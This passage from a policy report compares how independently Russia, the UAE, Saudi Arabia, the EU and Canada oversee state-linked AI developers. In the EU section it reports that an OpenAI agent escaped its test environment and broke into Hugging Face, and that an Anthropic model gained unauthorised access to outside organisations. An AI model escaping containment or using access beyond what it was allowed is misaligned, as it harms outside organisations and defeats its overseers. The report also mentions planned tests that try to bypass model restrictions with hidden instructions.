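The ministry's plans for testing changed considerably within four months. In August, *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки* (Antipov, 2026) described a scheme in which the developer would first examine its own model and submit the results with details of the model's design and filters. An accredited laboratory would then check the results, ask the model test questions about law and values, and try to bypass its restrictions with malicious instructions hidden in the input. *Российские ИИ будут проверять на духовность и нравственность* (CNews, 2026) reported that developers could choose among several approved laboratories and that the ministry would make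 the final decision.

The draft rules the ministry published in November work differently. Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) describes the following steps.

1. The Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, examines whether the model complies with the law and fits the "cultural context".
2. The developer sends the institute's opinion to the ministry with an application, and the ministry checks the documents.
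3. The ministry asks the security agencies for their approval.
4. A government commission on digital development makes the decision, on the proposal of its AI subcommittee. The ministry then enters the model in a register, which it plans to make public.

The ministry calls the institute an independent laboratory. Sberbank does not own the institute, but the state pays for the academy's institutes, so the institute is not independent of the developer's owner. Having a single laboratory prevents developers from choosing the most lenient one, as they might have done under the August plan, but it also means there will be no second laboratory to contradict the institute if it makes a mistake.

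The tests may be hard to run fairly. A presidential decree already lists the traditional values, so officials don't plan a new list, but they still have to turn ideas such as civic spirit, justice and historical memory into something measurable. Experts quoted in August wanted a fixed set of questions, reproducible results and rules for retesting after an update. Without these, two examiners could reach opposite verdicts on the same answer about the Second World War, and a developer could not easily show that either was wrong.

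A model could also do well on historical memory and still help a stranger break into a hospital's network. The attempts to bypass its restrictions might reveal this. The August plan assigned two security agencies, the FSB and FSTEC, to separately check models for government systems, but that check would do little for people who use the model at home.

Most large Russian developers already filter forbidden requests, and researchers have measured censorship in both GigaChat and YandexGPT, so the new content demand will probably formalise an existing practice. It also gives developers a financial reason to continue, because a model that fails the values test loses access to state support.

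### What industry won between March and July

The ministry published a much broader draft in March. *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), a lawyers' guide to the draft, says it covered AI systems from development to use. The law firm KKMP explains that it gave separate duties to model developers, system operators, service owners and users. A company that only added its own instructions and search function to somebody else's model would have counted as an operator.

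| Subject | March draft | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems in general | Models with at least one billion parameters |
| "Trusted" models | A third category, with stricter requirements | Dropped |
| Cross-border AI services | Banned | Ban dropped |
| Liability for harm | Rules for each participant | Detailed rules dropped |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Compulsory | Optional |
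| Traditional values | Included | Included |

Developers gained a good deal from these changes, particularly the removal of the liability rules, but they did not get the values clause removed. Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) reports that large companies and business associations criticised the first version and that the drafters only partly met their objections. Parliament then passed the bill in all three readings on 7 and 8 July, so most of the bargaining probably took place earlier.

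Both the companies and the president's council on civil legislation criticized the draft. The council argued that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, and Denuo attributes the cuts to that criticism. The changes in the table may be due partly to the council and partly to capture by the companies, but the published texts don't show whose objections led to them.

In this case, government alignment proved easier to defend than public alignment. The government was willing to give up rules that would have helped people harmed by AI systems claim compensation, but it kept the rule about official values.

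### Sberbank's advantage over Yandex

According to Meduza, a single anonymous source in the IT industry told the Russian outlet RBC in June that Sberbank's model met the criteria for sovereign status, while Yandex's qualified only as national. Parliament had not yet passed the law at that point, and no model can obtain either status before March 2027.

Technical evidence makes the claim plausible. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) quotes Yandex's documentation, which acknowledges that the company started training from the parameters of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than from random numbers, because this was about ten times faster. Tests by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe suggested that the models of T-Bank, the phone operator MTS and the retailer Wildberries are also based on Qwen, and that GigaChat was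 the only exception.

Even GigaChat may not fully fit Shadaev's description of a sovereign model as one with no borrowed components, because its developers acknowledged that DeepSeek's V3 model had inspired it. The commission will presumably accept it, since borrowing a design is different from borrowing trained parameters. Shadaev expects at least two sovereign models in the register by spring 2027, which would require either another developer to train a model from scratch or the commission to interpret the criteria generously.

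Novaya Gazeta's testers also found that GigaChat failed fairly basic tasks. If the reports are accurate, state-owned Sberbank would receive the higher status for a weaker model because of how it trained the model. A rule that allowed only sovereign models in schools and hospitals would then favour the state-owned company over its main private competitor. Natalya Kasperskaya, who runs the data-security company InfoWatch, fears a duopoly. She argues that the law entrenches both Sberbank and Yandex, ignores security and gives citizens almost no right to privacy or to refuse the use of AI. She has a commercial interest in stricter security rules, but her complaint about citizens' rights does not depend on it. AEB's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), a note for company managers and lawyers, also treats the law as a source of competition risks.

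Sberbank also has some influence through its expertise. Three of its employees, Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, wrote *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (2025), a journal article on how the country regulates AI. Vedomosti's *Минцифры разработало правила для развития ИИ* (2026) reports that the ministry prepared the November rules with IT specialists from the industry. Neither fact proves regulatory capture, since a ministry that excluded people who build models would write worse rules.

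### The UAE: one family and several posts

Three organisations in Abu Dhabi build AI models: G42, a group of AI companies; the government's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which publishes the open-weight Falcon models; and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), named after the UAE's president.

MBZUAI is less well placed than universities in many other countries to test a national model independently, because it built the Arabic model Jais with a G42 subsidiary in 2023. Falcon's open release does more for independent testing, because researchers abroad can download the model and publish their findings without permission from Abu Dhabi.

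G42's chair is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the president. He is also the government's national security adviser and leads the country's largest sovereign wealth fund (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). When Abu Dhabi created a council on AI and advanced technology policy in January 2024, he became its chair.

Suppose a G42 system leaked files from a ministry. The national security adviser would want to know how it happened, the policy council might consider new rules, and the company would want to limit the damage to its reputation. Sheikh Tahnoon would be responsible for all three responses. Unlike the official in Guriev's model, he also chairs the company. He might still act quickly, because a leak would harm the security he is responsible for and he could give orders to the company directly. No outsider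 could judge whether he had done enough.

### The ChatGPT for the Emirati government

The clearest report of a demand in the Emirates about what a model says concerns an American model. In February 2026, Albergotti reported that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government that would speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

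OpenAI officials confirmed that the company was designing the version for government use. But the report's claim about the political line comes from one unnamed person, who described what the client hoped for, not what OpenAI had agreed to build.

OpenAI would adjust its existing model for this purpose by training it further on selected examples, because training a new model would cost too much. Such adjustments are imperfect, since the same model can answer a question in different ways and users can sometimes get around its restrictions with their prompts. The general public in the UAE would keep the ordinary ChatGPT, with limits on content that Emirati law forbids, and OpenAI planned to tell users when a legal restriction affected an answer.

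A version that follows the official line can harm the public even if only officials use it, because they use such tools to prepare decisions about other people. If a civil servant asks whether a labour rule is hurting migrant workers, a model that has learned to describe government policy favourably could hide the harm from a minister who wanted to know about it, and the workers would continue to suffer.

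The partnership has since grown. On 2 November 2026, Abu Dhabi signed a series of agreements with OpenAI after the emirate's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (The National, *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education*, 2026). *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists four, covering government services, energy, investment and education. A first pilot uses AI to help check food import applications, and officials still make the final decision. Under another agreement, the state oil company Adnoc will deploy AI with OpenAI and G42 (Gnana, *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI*, 2026).

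A senior Abu Dhabi official said in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) that the partnership began in early 2026, which fits the February report. It is less clear whether the government now uses the tailored version, or whether that version follows the monarchy's line. We can infer little about how the model would describe the royal family from its use in approving rice shipments within minutes.

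The government offers two justifications. For years it has wanted models that are good at Arabic and reflect the country's culture and values, which American developers had little reason to provide. It also wants faster services. Both aims are reasonable, and neither requires the models to follow a political line.

OpenAI's involvement also affects who can exercise oversight. A government that replaced a G42 model with OpenAI's would often still be dealing with G42, which helped to develop the tailored ChatGPT and is a party to the Adnoc deal. This overlap may weaken the effect that a good foreign substitute should have in theory, which is to make a government stricter with its domestic developer.

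Unlike a state-owned developer, OpenAI could refuse an improper request, and it would face criticism in the United States if it agreed to one. It also has reasons to agree. MGX, a G42-backed investment company, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and G42 is part of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre programme, which includes a one-gigawatt campus in the UAE. When Albergotti wrote, Altman was looking for another $50 billion, and the UAE was a likely source.

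### Saudi Arabia: Humain and the Crown Prince

Saudi Arabia has the simplest chain of command of the three countries. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund announced the launch of the AI company Humain on 12 May 2025 (PIF, 2025). The fund owned Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman became the company's chair. He is also prime minister and chairs the fund.

In November 2026, the oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49 per cent of Humain, and PIF kept 51 per cent, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026) reports. Aramco is also contributing computing and other digital assets, according to Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026). The state controls Aramco too, so the new shareholder is not independent. Aramco also plans to be a customer, using Humain's services in its own operations.

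In the worked example, a state shareholding above 15 per cent was enough to keep a risky model running when the developer had a competitor. Humain has no domestic rival of similar size, and the Saudi state controls all of its shares, directly or through other companies. If Humain had to withdraw a model, state-controlled organisations would bear nearly all of the financial loss.

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), which sets policy on data and AI and enforces the kingdom's data-protection law, also created the country's best-known AI model. Its national AI centre developed ALLaM, an Arabic language model, and in May 2024 IBM and SDAIA announced the model's launch on IBM's AI platform (IBM, 2024). SDAIA's model-building team then became part of Humain in the merger that formed the company, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic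 AI model suite*.

Arabic Agentic AI, an anonymous website, presents this move as a solution to SDAIA's double role, since SDAIA kept making the rules and Humain took over building the models. The site is a weak source, but other reports of the merger support its basic account. The separation is an improvement because SDAIA has one less reason to hide ALLaM's faults now that it no longer builds the model.

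SDAIA still has two ties to Humain. Its own staff designed early versions of the model it would have to judge, and a serious fault might date from that period. More importantly, the Crown Prince also chairs SDAIA's board, so an SDAIA official who wanted to restrict ALLaM would be asking one of his organisations to act against another. When Humain released its chatbot in August 2025, SDAIA's president publicly praised it and credited the Crown Prince's vision, according to MEA Tech Watch's *SDAIA Chief Praises Launch of HUMAIN Chat, Saudi Arabia's Arabic AI App* (2025). Governments often praise national products, but a regulator who has done so will find it harder to announce later that the product is unsafe.

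### What Humain has disclosed about testing ALLaM

Most of the public information about ALLaM's testing comes from Humain. More than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators helped refine the August 2025 version, partly to align it with Islamic values, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*. Humain also said it had tested the model for sensitive uses, as Arab News' *Tech company Humain to launch Allam, first Saudi-developed Arabic AI model* reports.

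The number of evaluators is impressive for a small developer, and speakers of a dialect can find mistakes that an automatic test would miss. But they were helping to improve the product, which is different from examining it with the authority to recommend against its release.

*Humain to launch ALLaM, 1st fully locally-built Arabic AI Model* (Ismail, 2025) mentions "cultural and political safeguards" in the model and reports that Humain will never publish its training data. A political safeguard could stop the model from inciting violence between religious groups, but it could also stop the model from discussing the arrest of a critic. Outsiders can question the chatbot and compare its answers, but without the training data or the instructions given to evaluators, they will struggle to tell whether an evasive reply comes from a deliberate rule.

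GulfBase (2025) reports that one outside company, the Canadian developer Cohere, independently benchmarked the model, and calls it the most advanced Arabic model from the Arab world. That ranking concerns ability, and a model that is excellent at Arabic can still give unsafe medical advice. Cohere also had no power to delay the release.

The Saudi justification is both economic and cultural. PIF wants to diversify the economy and make the kingdom a competitive centre for AI. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants Arab countries to build models that reflect their own culture and values. Good Arabic material is scarce online, and English-language developers have often served speakers of Saudi or Egyptian dialect badly, so a model that understands them is useful. Humain, which the prime minister chairs, currently decides what counts as a Saudi value, and the benefit to users does not settle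 who should make that decision.

### How independent the supervisors are

The table compares the main developer in each country. For testing, it gives what the authorities or the developers have made public.

| | Sberbank (Russia) | G42 (UAE) | Humain (Saudi Arabia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main owner | Russian government | Abu Dhabi state investors, with Microsoft and others | PIF and Aramco |
| Who can choose its leaders | The government, through its majority | The shareholders; a brother of the president is chair | PIF, whose chair also chairs Humain |
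| Who makes the rules | Parliament, the government and the digital ministry | Federal and Abu Dhabi authorities, including the council that G42's chair leads | SDAIA and the government |
| Who tests the models | The Institute for System Programming, from 2027 if the draft rules pass | Little public information | Humain's own evaluators; Cohere for ability in Arabic |
| Is any of these independent of the owner? | No, though the institute is separate from Sberbank | No | Only Cohere, which has no authority |

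Russia comes closest to a formal procedure, with published criteria, a named laboratory and several offices that must agree. These offices can sometimes correct one another, as when the council on civil legislation objected to the March draft. But the council was defending the Civil Code, and no office is responsible for defending users against the government's demands. Kiselev blames Russia's technological stagnation on the lack of independent courts and political competition. This lack also makes it hard for a citizen to challenge a harmful model that the commission has approved.

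In the Gulf states, a single person can be owner, chair and policymaker, which has the advantage of speed. If an engineer's warning reaches Sheikh Tahnoon or the Crown Prince, either could stop a release the same day, whereas a Russian official might need the agreement of a ministry, two security agencies and a commission. But the warning has to reach the top, and if the person there does not want to act, nobody below can overrule him.

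Investors may put some independent pressure on Humain. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, reports that the company is preparing a share listing and seeking billions in outside capital. Private shareholders usually expect published accounts and a warning about serious risks, which would give outsiders some of the information they now lack. But they would also want revenue, and might not welcome a delay for safety reasons.

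In Russia, the most useful new evidence may come from the ministry's register of government-approved models, if it opens to the public as planned. The register could also show whether the commission ever revokes a model's status. If GigaChat were removed after failing a test, that would be a rare public sign that a government had acted against a developer it owns.

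## Case reports: privately owned champions in France and Canada

Mistral and Cohere belong mostly to private investors. The French and Canadian governments cannot dismiss the companies' managers as the Russian government could dismiss Sberbank's, so a minister who wants a model changed has to persuade, buy or legislate. Both governments also want their company to succeed. The EU AI Office, a supervisor outside the French government, has formal powers over Mistral's models. Cohere's supervisor in Canada is the federal government, which also promotes the company, although EU law applies to Cohere when it sells models in Europe.

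### The French state as investor and customer

Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. The French state has invested in the company through its public investment bank, Bpifrance, which backed Mistral earlier and invested again in the €3 billion round of September 2026. *France’s Mistral raises €3B for AI with an accent on sovereignty* (Lunden, 2026) lists more than twenty investors in that round. Samsung led it, with the Scaleup Europe Fund and the American firm PSG Equity as co-leaders. Luxembourg, which is also a customer, became a shareholder, so at least two EU member states now gain if Mistral does well.

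Bpifrance is one investor among many and presumably could not replace Mistral's managers on its own. The state may have more influence through its purchases than through its shares. According to Mistral (2026), the defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, works with the company on robotics, embedded systems and models that handle images as well as text, and on turning research into products for the French forces.

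The civil service is another customer. Mistral's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) describes a plan to give 10,000 civil servants the company's assistant, Le Chat, and an eventual goal of making it available to all 5.7 million public servants. The first group is fewer than one in 500 of the total. If Le Chat turned out to leak documents, the government could switch off that many accounts in an afternoon without disrupting most offices. With millions of users, the same decision would interrupt work in schools, hospitals and tax offices, and the harm from a halt would be much closer to the 100 in the worked example than to the 20. It would be sensible to write testing and withdrawal terms into the contracts while the state can still stop using Le Chat with little disruption.

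Mistral depends less on the state than an arms factory does. It serves more than 125 large companies, including Airbus and HSBC, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has projected revenue above $1 billion for 2026. It can therefore refuse a ministry's unreasonable requests, but it could also resist reasonable ones.

### The 2023 campaign over foundation models

Mistral had hardly any revenue or customers when it first influenced the rules that now apply to it. In June 2023, when the company was two months old, the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

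Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, reports that Mistral, which had 22 employees, soon met the head of the Commission department for digital policy, and that President Macron invited the company to dinner at the Élysée with another French start-up, Dust. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and the highest level of the state had made an announcement based on it the next.

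Cédric O advised Mistral, and the group described him as the company's main lobbyist. In 2022, as France's secretary of state for digital affairs, he had called for more regulation of AI, even if that made Europe's rules different from America's. A year later he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. He and Mensch also sat on the prime minister's advisory committee on generative AI.

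When O left office, France's authority for transparency in public life barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that French senators criticised his conflict of interest, and that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. It does not report that the authority found he broke its conditions.

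The company's stated reasons were economic. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha argued that Europe needed help to keep up with American and Chinese companies, and that the Act would kill innovation and make a sovereign European industry impossible. Aleph Alpha also argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate what people do with a model rather than the model itself, and the German government took up this argument. The same model can translate a menu or rank job applicants, and only the second use puts anyone's livelihood at risk.

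That argument works well for unfair hiring but badly for a model that can find security flaws, because the ability is built into the model and a hospital has no contract with a stranger who uses the model to attack it. If the developer doesn't address such a risk, nobody further down the supply chain is well placed to.

French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives in October 2023, and the three governments then jointly pushed for lighter duties. That December, after 36 hours of talks, negotiators dropped most of the obligations the Parliament had proposed. They kept transparency rules for general-purpose models and applied heavier duties only to models above a threshold of training compute. At the time, Corporate Europe Observatory believed that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only model above that threshold. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us".

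Corporate Europe Observatory considers this regulatory capture, and the access it documents is striking for such a small company. But access followed by a welcome result does not prove capture, and Stigler drew the wrong conclusion about heavy trucks from this kind of evidence. The governments also had their own motives. In April 2023, an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry more visible in AI because the press was paying attention to the subject. A ministry that wants to be seen with a successful national developer may seek lighter rules without much persuasion, like the official in Guriev's model who protects a company because its failure would reflect badly on him.

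The large American developers wanted lighter rules as well. Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, and Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The request came from political opponents and does not by itself prove that Mistral had done so.

Mistral has since made a capture argument of its own. Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) reports that in September 2026, as calls to slow and regulate AI grew in the United States, Mistral accused some companies of taking advantage of the situation to strengthen their market position. Mistral may well be right about its competitors, but it would also benefit if people believed the accusation.

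The European setting put one limit on what a national champion could obtain. If the law had been purely French, the president's view might have decided the outcome. In Brussels, France needed German and Italian support, and even then the three governments had to accept a threshold that Mistral might cross as it grew.

### What the AI Office can order

The AI Office's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. They escalate in three steps, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out by article of the EU AI Act.

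1. Under Article 91, the Office can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and other evidence of compliance.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most extreme case, it can require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

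The Office may open a structured dialogue with the company before an evaluation or an order. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with European competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is 1 per cent or €7.5 million for ignoring a request for information or refusing access. At the 3 per cent rate, Alphabet, Google's parent company, could owe more than €9 billion. If Mistral reaches its projected revenue of $1 billion, or roughly €870 million, its maximum fine would be about €26 million, less than 1 per cent of what it raised in September. That would annoy its investors but is unlikely to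 make it abandon a valuable model, so the power to restrict or withdraw a model is the more serious threat to a developer of Mistral's size.

The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for when these are not enough. Informal talks are quick, and engineers may speak more freely when nobody is preparing a fine. But such talks also resemble the patches and warnings that theory leads us to expect from a supervisor who stands to lose from a withdrawal. The public can't easily tell whether they are productive or lenient.

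Staffing may limit the Office more than its legal powers do. In July it had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, wants the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That is a reasonable use of scarce examiners, but a developer that trails the frontier while supplying the defence ministry would get less attention.

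### Whether a Mistral model carries systemic risk

The heavier duties apply only to systemic-risk models. Providers must test these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A model is presumed to be in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to an online compliance guide to the Act. That threshold is a tenth of California's and very slightly above Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

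In its public register, Mistral itself classifies its Large 3 model of December 2025 simply as a "General Purpose AI Model", and it offers the documentation for download. Large 4, launched in October 2026, is harder to classify. It has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time, and Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres.

These numbers allow a rough estimate. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data:

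6 × 49 billion × tokens = 10^25, so tokens ≈ 34 trillion.

Large 4 would therefore cross the threshold if Mistral trained it on more than about 34 trillion tokens, which is a lot but feasible for a flagship model. The hardware gives a second estimate. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations per second, which is plausible for this generation, the whole cluster would perform 10^25 operations in about a month, and a developer could easily train its largest model for longer than that. Large 4 may well be above the threshold, but neither estimate is conclusive, because the first depends on the amount of training data and the second on how long and how efficiently the chips ran.

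Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, explains that even if a model crosses the threshold, its provider can argue that its particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that the provider never reported. It is supposed to publish a list of systemic-risk models, and an entry for Large 4 would settle whether it counts as one.

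There is a good case for treating Large 4 as a systemic-risk model whatever the calculation shows. Mistral advertises it as one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity. It scored 82 per cent, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing a real software vulnerability and then repairing it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral says that a model that performs such tasks helps defenders, who often have to prove that a flaw is real before anyone will fix it, and points out that attackers already trick closed models into helping them.

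Both points are fair, but an attacker who has to trick a model loses time and may leave traces with its provider. An attacker who runs a willing model on their own computer avoids both problems. Large 4 also narrows the gap between sole developers and the Chinese open-weight models. In a blind comparison that Mistral ran with the data company Surge AI, professional annotators rated Large 4's code slightly above that of Kimi K3, which the British and American institutes tested in July. Writing good code is a different skill from breaking into networks, but Kimi K3 no longer looks far ahead of anything a sole developer could publish.

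### What Mistral has signed and shown

Mistral signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that gives companies a recognised way to comply with the Act. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the other signatories, while Meta declined to sign. According to Christoph, the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in signatories, and companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

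The paperwork for any general-purpose model includes technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. Large 3 and Large 4 came out too late for that grace period, so the Office can already ask about them.

In October, before publishing Large 4, Mistral also arranged for "state authorities", cybersecurity companies and other partners to test a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. This is more useful than testing the ordinary chatbot because it shows what the model can do once somebody has removed its restraints. "State authorities" could mean INESIA (France's AI evaluation institute), the defence ministry or a foreign agency. The difference matters because a military agency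 might examine the same cyber skills in order to use them. An overseer would also need to be able to recommend against release, but Mistral had already announced that it would publish the model by the end of the month.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers before the Office, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

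According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the Office asked companies how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The Office separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

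Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the safety questions. She said the Office had not written to some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Mistral, like OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it. The Office may have sent a provider no request because the provider had been unusually open, or because the Office had given it less attention, and one would have to read the correspondence to know which.

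OpenAI and Anthropic did receive requests. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and demanded more. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

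On 11 September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, went further, reminding companies that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents. The Office has thus shown that it will reject voluntary disclosure it finds inadequate. But it did so with two American companies after widely known incidents, which is an easier test than questioning a European favourite before anything has gone wrong.

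### Recalling a model that anyone can download

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October, running the model on the company's own servers. It published the weights on 29 October, and Reuters' *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026) noted that anyone could download the model and run it independently.

For those 23 days, an order to withdraw Large 4 could have worked almost completely, because Mistral could have switched the model off. To issue an order within that period, the Office would have had to notice a problem, obtain information, probably hold a dialogue and reach a decision in about the time it took to send its first letters after its powers began. Since then, an order could only make Mistral remove the download and stop serving the model to customers.

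A supervisor of an open-weight developer therefore has to do most of its work before release. The Act helps a little by requiring providers to tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Office could use that notice to ask for test results early, or to seek a binding commitment from Mistral to delay publishing the weights until outside testers have finished. Such a commitment would resemble the checkpoints that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed for an American project, except that it would have to come from the company. A delay would also be less disruptive than a recall, because customers could keep using the model on Mistral's servers and only those who wanted to run it themselves would have to wait.

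Open release also helps oversight. Any university can now test Large 4 without asking Mistral or the AI Office for access, and can publish a fault that both would have preferred to discuss privately.

### How independent the AI Office is

The AI Office does not depend on the French government for its budget or appointments, so a call from the Élysée should carry less weight with its examiners than with a French ministry. But the Office is part of the European Commission, which also wants European AI companies to succeed. Virkkunen both speaks for the enforcement of the AI Act and holds the technological sovereignty portfolio. Mistral describes Large 4 as "Forged in Europe" and "Built for AI sovereignty", so an official who proposed withdrawing it would be asking her to restrict the product that best promotes her own policy.

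The Scaleup Europe Fund also makes the EU an indirect investor in a company it supervises, to the extent that the fund holds Commission money, even though an outside manager runs the fund. This financial tie is probably small. The September round raised €3 billion in total, and Mistral was worth about €21 billion afterwards, so the new investors together bought about a seventh of the company if the round consisted of new shares. The fund was one of more than twenty participants, and its own stake must be well below that. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, a stake that small would not have changed the government's decision.

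The political tie seems more serious than the financial one, because the Commission handed the fund over to somebody else but cannot do the same with its hopes for European AI.

American pressure gives the Office some reason to be even-handed. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay a big price. If the Office treated Mistral more gently than OpenAI, Washington would have a strong argument for retaliation. But the Office could also be even-handed by being lenient with everyone.

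The Office has opened some channels that depend less on its own initiative. These include a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a way for companies that build on a model to report problems with it. A bank that finds a fault in Large 4 can now tell the Office directly, and a record of ignored complaints would embarrass the Office if it became public.

### Cohere and its second government

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, sells AI mainly to businesses such as the Royal Bank of Canada. In April 2026, it announced a plan to combine with Aleph Alpha, the German company that had lobbied alongside Mistral three years earlier. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, attended the announcement in Berlin. Cohere's shareholders would own about 90 per cent of the combined company. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*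 treats the deal as an acquisition by Cohere that both governments preferred to call a merger.

The companies signed the agreement on 16 September. Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, reports that the deal still needed regulatory approvals and that the companies expected to complete it before the end of the year. The combined company would keep the Cohere name, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin.

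The German retail group Schwarz has committed €500 million in financing to the combined company, which would offer its services on Schwarz's cloud, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026) relays a report that a consortium backed by the Canadian government might invest a further $3 billion. At the reported valuation of $20 billion, that would buy the consortium roughly 13 to 15 per cent of the company. The government's share would depend on how much of the money it supplied.

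The German government plans to become an anchor customer, a large early buyer whose orders give a company steady income and reassure others. This could help oversight, because such an important buyer can insist on test results, incident reports and the right to bring in its own examiners, and because Germany would lose less prestige than Canada if a Toronto company's model failed. But the German government has presented the merger as an answer to its dependence on American suppliers, so its digital minister would find it awkward to cancel the contract a year later.

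German offices may also lose a fairly neutral adviser in the merger. According to The Next Web, Aleph Alpha had moved away from building its own large models and towards helping clients use AI from any developer, though its co-chief executive still describes it as a developer of specialised models. Such an adviser can tell a ministry that another company's model is safer, but once Aleph Alpha belongs to Cohere, it will have a reason to recommend Cohere's models.

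Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" when it signed the agreement. Such safeguards usually protect a company against foreign control, which would matter to a German ministry worried about a later sale to an American buyer, but they would not help the ministry find out whether the model gives dangerous answers.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute advises the federal government. With good engineers, it can find faults, but somebody else has to act on them, and Solomon has publicly supported the company's expansion. His position resembles that of the Saudi regulator who praised Humain's chatbot, although as a Canadian minister he has to answer to an elected parliament and a free press if he ignores a warning.

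### What an outside overseer adds

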